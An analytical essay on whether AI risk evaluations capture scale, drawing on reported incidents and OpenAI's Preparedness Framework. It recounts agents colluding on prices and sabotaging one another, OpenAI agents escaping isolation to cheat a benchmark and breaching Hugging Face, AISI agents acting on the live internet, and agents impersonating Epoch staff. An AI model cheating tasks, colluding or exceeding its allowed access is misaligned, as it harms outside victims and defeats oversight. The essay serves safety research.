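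Copies of a model will not necessarily cooperate, though Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that they would. When Anthropic told three copies to convert the same program into three different programming languages, they began to sabotage each other. Groups built on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours.

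Agents that fail to coordinate can still harm other people. In one run, agents competing for a shared computing queue submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. The agents achieved almost nothing, but anyone else who needed the queue would have had trouble using it.

Some harms, such as price-fixing, require several agents by definition, so a test of one agent can't reveal them, even with an unlimited budget. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices by reading the public listings.

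### Hugging Face, July 2026

The agents in Anthropic's experiments communicated because the researchers gave them a forum. In July 2026, a much larger group of agents at OpenAI set up a forum without permission, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour: Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found over six days at the company.

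On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks each agent to exploit a flaw in one piece of software. OpenAI intended the agents to work in complete isolation. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat. That evening, one of them set up a message board. More than 50 others joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July. Together they posted over 70,000 messages and files. Assuming OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6% of them were in contact.

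The group gradually organised itself. At first, most messages were questions and requests for help. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived that became a central coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of the total on the board during its active periods, and the agents that took them often passed parts of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues traced assignments for 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agents also agreed on signals for claiming a job or telling others to stop. These signals didn't always work, and some efforts ended in duplicated work and conflict.

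Most of the agents had different tasks, so it is not obvious why they helped each other. Eric Wallace, a researcher at OpenAI, said the agents reasoned that helping the group could save everyone time (SC Media, *Black Hat 2026*, 2026). A general way to cheat would have worked for all of them. The board also held information from earlier agents, so a discovery could remain available after the run that produced it ended.

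The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this shared project, as the agents looked for clues about how the benchmark scored them. Early in the morning of 11 July, one agent found an initial way in. After another agent confirmed it, hundreds dropped their other work and built on the discovery. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% joined quickly. About 700 took part in total.

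According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the intruders gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers before its security team contained them. Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions from the campaign, which lasted about 108 hours between 9 and 13 July. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds, but only about 25 for each of the 700 agents. Many agents may have done very little, or the records may be far from complete.

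Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Those runs included all the main coordinators of the attack that they had identified. The agents had also found little that helped them cheat, which may also have contributed to the decline.

### How much did coordination help?

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. One reason was that some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer.

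Suppose one agent gives up its 5% chance of success to run an experiment that raises the chances of 200 others from 5% to 6%. The group gains two expected successes and loses 0.05. An agent with a single run and no partners would gain nothing from the same experiment, because it would have no task left on which to use the result. This kind of sacrifice is the clearest example in the incident of something that a group could do and a lone agent could not.

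But in the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the group never reached its main goal, a general way to get a passing score on the impossible tasks. The researchers caution that, without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were. They also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Wallace was less cautious and described the communication between agents as a "Cambrian explosion in intelligence".

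Sharing research hurt the agents in one respect, because their shared board spread a mistaken belief along with their discoveries. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct answers to its tasks, and could have cheated successfully. But the agents believed that a second check would disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer in the wrong way. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had never implemented, and attacked another company in the process.

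The incident had no proper control group. Thousands of agents never found the board, but those that did had usually received an impossible task, which gave them a stronger reason to look for a way to cheat. A difference in behaviour between the two groups could therefore come from the tasks rather than from communication. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to give the same impossible tasks to connected and isolated agents, with the same total budget.

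Wijk and colleagues also judged the group against a lone AI agent, which leaves open whether a skilled human intruder could have found the same flaws. If one could have, the incident would be better evidence that agents can replace scarce human labour than that a group of agents can exceed human skill. Both would matter to a company defending itself, but they support different conclusions about capability tests.

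To measure its models' raw ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had switched off the safety classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests in its products. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents would behave this way with the usual safeguards. It is much better evidence about the tests, because an evaluation of single agents on single tasks had turned into a campaign by hundreds of agents. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot.

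### Smaller incidents at AISI and Epoch AI

Later that month, AISI had an incident of its own, in which the number of agents seems to have mattered less. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs on two hacking challenges. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. A single agent took most of these actions in one sustained line of activity. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters.

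The large number of runs still made the behaviour easier to detect. A random sample of ten of AISI's 122 runs would have had a 41% chance of containing no unsanctioned action. Even a single run with such an action could have shown how persistent an agent can be, but only if the sample included it.

The third case began as a test of how agents respond to an impossible task. In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that do not exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that in three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up, along with 487 messages. Some messages claimed to be from Epoch employees. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono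 aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the tests involved 80 agents. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this.

Each of the 40 agents sent about five requests a minute. In three hours, they sent more than twice as many requests as the actions Hugging Face recovered from four and a half days of the intrusion into its systems. But the agents' requests went to a decoy, while the Hugging Face intruders gained control of real servers. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of the harm a group has done, although it may help defenders notice an attack.

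The agents also found a way to exchange messages and shared what they had learned about attacking the site. In one test, on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, an agent posted a technique and another used it to complete its task. The first agent's work let the second start further along, as in the three-step example, but we can't tell from one case how much faster a whole group would become. Epoch had agreed to further tests, which produced over 65,000 more requests to its real systems. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

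## Do safety frameworks and official guidance count scale?

A developer's capability thresholds determine which safeguards it has promised to put in place. If the thresholds covered only what one agent can do, a developer could learn that groups of agents are dangerous and still have no rule requiring it to act. OpenAI's thresholds are a good case to examine because OpenAI has judged a model to be at its highest capability level and because its agents attacked Hugging Face.

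OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Element of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Help a novice create a known threat | None |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention | Automation |
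| Cybersecurity, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Volume, automation |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Automation, number of systems |
| AI self-improvement, High | Help as much as a capable engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher would | Amount of labour |
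| AI self-improvement, Critical | Do research at a superhuman level, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Speed, duration |

Only the High threshold in biology is purely about expertise, and even there OpenAI describes the resulting risk as more likely and more frequent attacks. None of the six thresholds mentions cost.

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity comes closest to what critics of per-task tests want. A model can meet it by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI says it is concerned that this could increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks", so at least one developer's threshold takes scale into account. But OpenAI attaches no number to the volume, so a model that could carry out one such attack a day would meet the threshold,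 as would one that could carry out ten thousand.

Volume counts for much less above OpenAI's High level. OpenAI defines High as a significant increase in an existing risk and Critical as a qualitatively new threat without precedent, so a thousandfold increase in ordinary break-ins would probably leave a model at High. Self-improvement is an exception, because research that stays fast enough for long enough counts as Critical even if no single piece of it is remarkable.

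OpenAI also has criteria for which dangers get thresholds. One is that people could not already cause the harm at the same scale or cost with older tools, so a large increase in volume can qualify. But the harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Harm that builds up slowly from many small cases is unlikely to meet these criteria. At $1,000 a victim, online fraud would need 100 million victims to cause even $100 billion in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, and said that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions.

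OpenAI sets no separate threshold for persistence. It lists "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, as a subject for research. It also lists autonomous replication, which includes a model's ability to resist shutdown and expand its own operations. This is close to Karnofsky's scenario, but OpenAI considered the threat too poorly understood to set a threshold. Its main response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on safeguards against a model acting on its own, but only for models already rated High or Critical in another area.

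In late 2025, OpenAI also described its High threshold in cybersecurity in terms of skill, without mentioning scale. Under that description, a model meets the threshold if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI was nonetheless worried about models working alone for longer, which could make brute-force attacks possible. As evidence, OpenAI cited a success rate on hacking exercises that had risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

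### The evidence behind one Critical rating

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. It gave most of its reasons in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's tests and safeguards.

Astra scored 100% on one of the cybersecurity tests, ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Astra had five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt gained full control of the program, Astra received full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, it received partial credit for the intermediate steps reached across all five attempts.

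Because ExploitBench combines five attempts, a perfect score does not mean Astra succeeds every time. If attempts were independent and all the flaws were equally hard, a model with a 56% success rate per attempt would get a perfect score about half the time. The score may also be too high because, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that instead.

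OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol with far fewer tokens, and also found and used two flaws nobody had reported. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

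This evidence fits the Critical threshold, which is mostly about skill. One genuine success in five attempts is enough to show that a model can do something. None of the tests described in *Path to Astra* varied the number of agents, but OpenAI did not need such a test to reach this verdict. The number of attempts matters much more when evaluators conclude that a model is below a threshold, since the model might have succeeded with a thousand more attempts.

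Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes some failures of this kind. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and grouped them by predicted difficulty.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
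| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks on evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's threshold refers to hardened targets, and OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra compromise two. The word "fully" may explain the difference, but it also shows how much a verdict can depend on the choice of target. Irregular does not give the token budget or the number of attempts per challenge, so we cannot infer from Astra's score of zero on the elite challenges how it would do with a hundred times as many attempts.

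The long scenarios require planning and recovery from failures, so they test some persistence. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten, which is a better guide than the 59% average to what an attacker with several tries could do. But an attacker who makes thousands of attempts also has to avoid being noticed, and Astra was hardly better at evasion than its predecessor.

Irregular also found that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. This matters for scale because an attacker could afford more runs. But the cost per success, which includes the cost of failed runs, may have fallen by less. If successful runs halve in price while failed runs continue until they reach the limit, an attacker saves much less than half.

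### Ruling out a danger in biology

OpenAI used four sets of questions about laboratory work to test whether Astra reached its High threshold for biology. It counted refusals as correct answers, since a refusal can hide knowledge. On a set of 60 questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in publications, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% level that OpenAI had chosen as a warning sign. Astra passed the warning level on three of the four sets, so OpenAI treated it as High.

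This is a cautious way to score knowledge, but it does not measure how likely or frequent attacks would be, which is the risk OpenAI attaches to the threshold. Righetti's estimates showed that frequency also depends on how many people try and for how long. OpenAI says laboratory trials with novices might eventually change its conclusion.

For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of biological experiments. Astra scored below the warning level on all four. On the test about mutations in a human protein, it scored 0.40 and the warning level was 0.60. OpenAI calls these levels preliminary and based several of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A fixed level also doesn't account for how many predictions a user could check. A laboratory that can test many candidates needs less accurate predictions than one that can test only one. But each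 test in biology takes materials and skilled work, so extra attempts are much harder to make than in hacking.

OpenAI's framework treats the result of any one-time effort to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, and the system card lists longer runs and "novel interactions" among the things that might reveal greater abilities. The finding that Astra is below Critical in biology still rests on such results, so it is weaker than the finding that it is Critical in cybersecurity.

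### Where OpenAI already counts attempts

OpenAI comes closer to measuring scale when it tests safeguards. In one jailbreak test, automated attackers converse with Astra and adapt to its answers. OpenAI reports the results by the number of attacks allowed, and Astra counts as safe at *n* attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is pass^k from the defender's side, and the resulting curve shows how protection declines as an attacker keeps trying. OpenAI could plot a similar curve for ExploitBench, showing the share of flaws exploited after one attempt, five, fifty and so on.

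Its test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or document that try to take over an agent) shows why an average is less informative when an attacker can try many times. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an 18-fold reduction in the failure rate. If attacks were independent, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other safeguards in its products, so the 88% figure is not the chance of a successful attack on a real user.

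OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, a sample large enough to reveal fairly rare behaviour. Its monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often in Astra as in GPT-5.6 Sol. But if OpenAI's staff gave Astra more than twice as many tasks as they gave its predecessor, the total number of incidents could still rise.

OpenAI also deserves credit for testing with large budgets. In the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, it gave some agents far more tokens for reasoning than its products allow. It later found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the unauthorised message board. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A test with small budgets and solvable tasks would have revealed much less of this behaviour.

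OpenAI had also been running tens of thousands of agents at once, the scale that critics of per-task tests have in mind. But it was using them to produce separate scores, and learned only by accident what they could do as a group.

### A new threat model and the old thresholds

After the incident, OpenAI changed its description of the danger. It argued that organisations could once assume a sophisticated attack needed continuous human direction, but should no longer assume that attacks are "constrained by the attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers". Agents can continue from one task to the next, share discoveries and build on each other's progress. They can also combine weaknesses that look harmless when a security team assesses them separately. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and considers this a credible near-term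 threat.

OpenAI addressed this advice to organisations that have to defend themselves, and did not present it as an amendment to its framework. But the framework requires tests to approximate everything the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get out of a system. If that attacker may now have hundreds of cooperating agents, this requirement implies that OpenAI's capability tests should include such groups.

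The changes that OpenAI announced were mostly of another kind:

- It restricted network access for its research systems and put risky agents in stronger sandboxes.
- It extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.
- It planned more training and testing of how agents interact, so that they would resist messages from unverified channels.
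- It began drawing up rules for escalating incidents, with unauthorised coordination between agents as one of the triggers.

OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the benchmark involved, adding decoy systems that a model might attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added to the system card that a lack of failures in its alignment tests does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

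The new interaction tests measure what agents are inclined to do when they meet. They could show that Astra would refuse to join an unauthorised group, but not how much a group could achieve if an attacker built one on purpose or if a model with the same skills but weaker training joined one.

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds stayed the same at least through 1 September, when it rated Astra Critical under the same two conditions as in its 2025 framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new one was on the way. OpenAI's August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, has headings for research security, monitoring and alignment research.

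This leaves a gap between High and Critical. OpenAI has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, so the threshold that refers to scaling is already in effect. If the next model allows ten times as many ordinary attacks for the same money, that increase won't trigger another threshold, because Critical depends on whether the model can find new flaws or devise new kinds of attack in hardened systems.

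In November, OpenAI published some volume figures for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. Researchers also used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI offers it to vetted customers so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Calculating throughput from these counts would also require knowing how long the work took, how many attempts failed and how much people contributed.

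### Limiting scale without measuring it

A developer can reduce the risk from scale without measuring it precisely, because it has some control over how many agents run and how many attempts each can make. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. The agents that probed Epoch AI's decoy in October sent more than 36,000 requests in three hours, or about 118 every 35 seconds. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, so the time it takes to notice a problem may matter more.

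OpenAI's framework includes some limits on scale and persistence. Possible safeguards include detecting malicious users before they reach "an unacceptable scale of harm" and denying a model the means to persist long enough to carry out an attack. A model rated High in cybersecurity must also have safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI does not define "large-scale" or "unacceptable" with a number, so outsiders cannot easily check when either applies.

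Monitoring every agent also becomes more expensive as the number of agents grows. Constantin puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If that share stays constant, a developer that runs ten times as many agents needs ten times as much computing for monitoring and has to investigate more false alarms.

None of this helps much against agents that run on computers the developer doesn't control. OpenAI can stop a model on its own computers, but it can't stop a copy that an attacker has stolen or a freely available model on a criminal group's servers. In those cases, the model's capability and the attacker's budget determine the scale of the campaign.

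OpenAI repeats its assessment when the conditions of use change significantly, such as when it releases a model's weights or adds important features. Its examples don't include running many more copies of the same model. Persistent use has at least prompted an addition to the system card, which since 29 September has included an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

### What outside guidance asks for

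CSIS proposes a list of what evaluations should measure that includes scale explicitly:

1. Which harm the test is about, and at what threshold.
2. Who might cause it, and what resources they already have.
3. Which obstacle the model takes away or makes easier to overcome.
4. How far this alters speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise needed.
5. Where people still have to step in, and which physical limits still apply.
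6. Whether defenders could benefit from the same capability.

The reasoning behind it uses the image of a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular actor can cause a particular harm. Money, equipment and expertise are rungs the actor already has, and AI may add others, sometimes just by working faster or in greater volume. The same model can therefore be dangerous in the hands of a state laboratory and nearly useless to a novice.

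OpenAI's published evidence on Astra covers much of this list. The framework specifies harms and thresholds, and *Path to Astra* discusses the lack of human guidance and the use of Astra for defence. The evidence is weakest on the fourth item. OpenAI reports that Astra uses fewer tokens, but in arguing for the Critical rating it doesn't estimate how many more attacks a given actor could carry out, and it says little about the resources a particular attacker would have. By contrast, its High threshold in biology specifies a novice with basic technical training.

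The list puts scale alongside four other kinds of change but gives no method for measuring any of them, so an evaluator could satisfy it with a single sentence about speed. CSIS does recommend separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states, with and without the model, and tests that continue after release, but developers are free to ignore this advice.

Official American guidance starts from a similar comparison. CSIS likens its approach to the misuse guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, which considers how much risk a model adds to what an actor could already do. This is a sensible way to assess the risk from one actor, but as with the uplift ratio of Vaccaro and colleagues, the total risk also depends on how many actors there are and how often each tries.

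The answer also depends on which tools count as already available. If evaluators compare each new model with the one before it, every release may appear to add only a little. But if each release raised the number of attacks by 20%, ten releases would multiply it by more than six. OpenAI partly avoids this problem in biology by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. It also allows itself to relax a safeguard when another developer has released a comparable model without one, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

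## When is skill per task still the right thing to measure?

Tests of single tasks were enough for OpenAI to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. They are also cheaper than tests of whole campaigns, and their results are easier to repeat and compare. Five good arguments support keeping them as the main measure, and each holds for some kinds of harm.

### A thousand times zero

An agent that has no chance of success gains nothing from more attempts. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) states this precisely. Let *Θ* be the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task drawn at random. As the number of attempts grows, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once approaches

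$$1 - P(\Theta = 0)$$

Tasks that an agent cannot do at all limit its success rate, however large its budget. Some agents seem to get stuck this way. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed runs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, yet doubling that budget made little difference.

But a test almost never shows that the chance is zero, only that nothing worked in a few tries. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* describes two imaginary sets of tasks with the same average success rate, 10%, and the same correlation between attempts. In one set, every task is possible, though some are very hard. In the other, 47% of the tasks are impossible. Its formulas give these results:

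| Attempts at each task | Solved if every task is possible | Solved if 47% are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 35% | 34% |
| 10 | 52% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 53% |

An evaluator who stopped after five attempts could hardly tell the two sets apart, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts would notice the difference.

Rare behaviour is just as easy to miss. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the most capable model did irreversible damage on only one of 20 tasks. A single run of that task would miss the damage 84% of the time, and ten independent runs would still miss it 17% of the time.

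An agent can also fail a task because it lacks information. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, suggests that if a small hint reliably turns failure into success, the agent may have lacked context rather than ability. A real attacker might get that context, for example from a former employee of the target.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, because attackers have limited money. If an attempt costs $10 and one in ten million succeeds, each success costs $100 million on average. Evaluators therefore need to show only that the chance of success per attempt is too low for any plausible budget, not that it is zero. For hacking, this can still take hundreds of thousands of test runs. Repeated testing is unnecessary when the task is physically impossible for the agent, as when an agent that has only a computer would have to grow a biological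 virus.

### Multiplying a published score

If a developer publishes a success rate of 2%, a bank that expects 500 attempts can work out that about ten will succeed. A government that expects 50,000 can do the same, and neither has to run a full campaign to find out. This calculation works when an attacker tries each of many targets once and the targets resemble those in the test.

Repeated attempts help less when attackers return to targets that have already resisted them. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) estimates the value of retrying from four recorded runs of a programming agent on each of 500 software faults. One attempt per fault fixed 59.7%, and four attempts fixed 70.0%. Four attempts would have fixed 97% if all the faults had been equally hard.

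The average cost per fixed fault rose from $0.70 to $1.32, even though the agent stopped as soon as it succeeded. Because the easy faults were fixed early, each additional fix cost about $3 on the second attempt, $7 on the third and $10 on the fourth. An analyst who assumed a constant cost per success would greatly overestimate what a persistent attacker could afford.

Huang's agent started each attempt afresh, with nothing learned from earlier failures. If an attacker keeps partial progress, or their agents share findings, simple multiplication can underestimate the attacker's success. Copies of a model may also fail together. Outsiders can't tell from a published success rate which of these applies, so they can't correct for it.

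### Whose budget?

The same model may be available to a student with $50 and to an intelligence service with a data centre. A test of the model cannot reveal who will use it. It may therefore seem better to leave scale to threat modelling, which means working out who might cause a harm, how, and with what resources. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a worked example for criminal groups:

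$$10 \text{ groups} \times 200 \text{ attacks a year} \times 0.064 \text{ chance of success} \times 0.8 \text{ million dollars}$$

The result is about $102 million of harm a year. A test of an AI model would mainly help estimate the chance of success. Analysts can check the other figures in ways that evaluators cannot. For instance, the example implies ransom income of about $210,000 a year, before costs, for each member of a ten-person gang, and analysts can compare that with what criminals are known to earn. If the number of gangs doubles, they can change that one figure without repeating the test.

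But the number of attacks also depends on the model. If a new model let each gang make 400 attacks a year with the same people and money, the harm would double even if the chance of success stayed at 6.4%. The number of attacks a gang can make for a given sum depends on how many tokens each attack takes, how often a person has to help a stuck agent, and whether agents can divide the work without interfering with each other.

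Models differ a lot in how much they gain from more tool calls. On Cybench, most of the models in *Beyond Success Rate* stopped solving more tasks after about 50 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving more after 800.

A sensible division of labour would be for threat modellers to estimate the number of attackers and their budgets, and for evaluators to measure what the model achieves at each budget. If evaluators report results for only one budget, threat modellers have to guess the rest.

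The argument is weakest when an AI system acts on its own, because then no human user sets the budget. Whether the system rents more computers, recruits other agents or gives up is part of its own behaviour. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that evaluators assessing misuse need to consider only the abilities that people can bring out of a model, but an autonomous system might use abilities that no evaluator has found.

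### Attempts that set off alarms

A thousand clumsy break-in attempts may alert a security team that would have missed one skilled intruder. The team can then block addresses, change passwords and repair the flaw, which makes later attempts harder. In such cases, a few good attempts may be worth more than many poor ones, and the right thing to measure is skill per attempt, including skill at staying hidden.

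Skill per task is still the right thing to measure when each attempt is more likely to get the whole campaign stopped than to succeed. Defenders will then probably shut the attacker out before the first success, however many attempts the budget allows. This requires someone to notice an attempt and the response to affect later attempts. Blocking one address does little against an attacker with a thousand others, and an alert at one company doesn't help the next victim if nobody passes it on.

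Attackers can also keep most of their attempts out of sight. An agent can look for flaws in its own copy of a program, fail a thousand times, and attack the real target only once it has an exploit that works. The defender sees only one skilled attempt, so volume can make up for low skill per attempt even where stealth matters.

Defenders who notice an attack also do not always stop it in time. Hugging Face's security team contained the July attack only after the agents had gained control of servers. However, stealth was more expensive for two models in *StealthBench* (2026), where a success that also passed a review of the agent's conduct cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much as a plain success.

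### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

Even successful attempts may add little to the final result. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier. Their estimates combine the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

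| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, thus rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by weak links: at each stage, somebody has to review the work and fit it together, and people have not become faster at this to the same extent. They fitted a simple model to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. If output at one stage grows by a factor *G*, output at the next stage grows by a factor *G′*, where

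$$\frac{1}{G'^{\,3}} = \frac{0.75}{G^3} + 0.25$$

Even if *G* were infinite, *G′* would be only about 1.59. An unlimited supply of code would raise releases by about 9% after all five steps from code to release. Autocomplete actually raised them by 10%. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and the limit disappears if AI fully automates the later stages too. The bottleneck is moving, since newer agents already create pull requests on their own.

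A release also achieves little if nobody uses it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not increase. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether people have too little time to discover them.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They followed a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, active developers were making 2.09 times as many pull requests each, on average, as in early 2025. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and engineers did not later reverse a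 larger share of changes.

Most of the extra work was therefore merged, but merging is only a middle step in the production chain, where Demirer and colleagues also found large gains. The steady merge rate is also weak evidence of steady quality, because the company had changed its checks. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

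Spending on AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months. He et al.'s main estimate of the increase due to AI, 1.46 times, is also smaller than the raw figure. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

### Is an attack like a software release?

Many attacks also have stages that depend on people. A ransomware gang has to negotiate with victims and launder the money, and someone who uses AI to design a pathogen still has to make it. If AI speeds up only the early stages, the harm may grow far less than the number of attempts.

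Checking can be another bottleneck. In an example from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, only 1% of a system's proposed conclusions are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it would accept 90 correct ones and 99 wrong ones. An attacker who acted on the accepted conclusions would waste more than half of that effort.

For hacking, however, the comparison with lawful software is probably too reassuring. An intruder usually finds out at once whether an exploit works. A company reviews code because mistakes could hurt its own customers, but a criminal can skip the review and let the harm fall on victims. A break-in also doesn't need people to choose it, as an app does. Fraud and persuasion are more like apps, since they compete for people's attention. RAND's agent solved a whole set of hacking challenges with almost no human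 help, so the need for human labor may no longer limit that part of an attack.

Averages also matter less to an attacker who needs only one success. A thousand apps without users are worth almost nothing, but a thousand attempted exploits could cause a disaster even if only one gets into a hospital's network.

The evidence from He and colleagues may even count against the idea that high volume makes attackers easier to detect. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment. A security team with three times as many alerts might also start to skim them.

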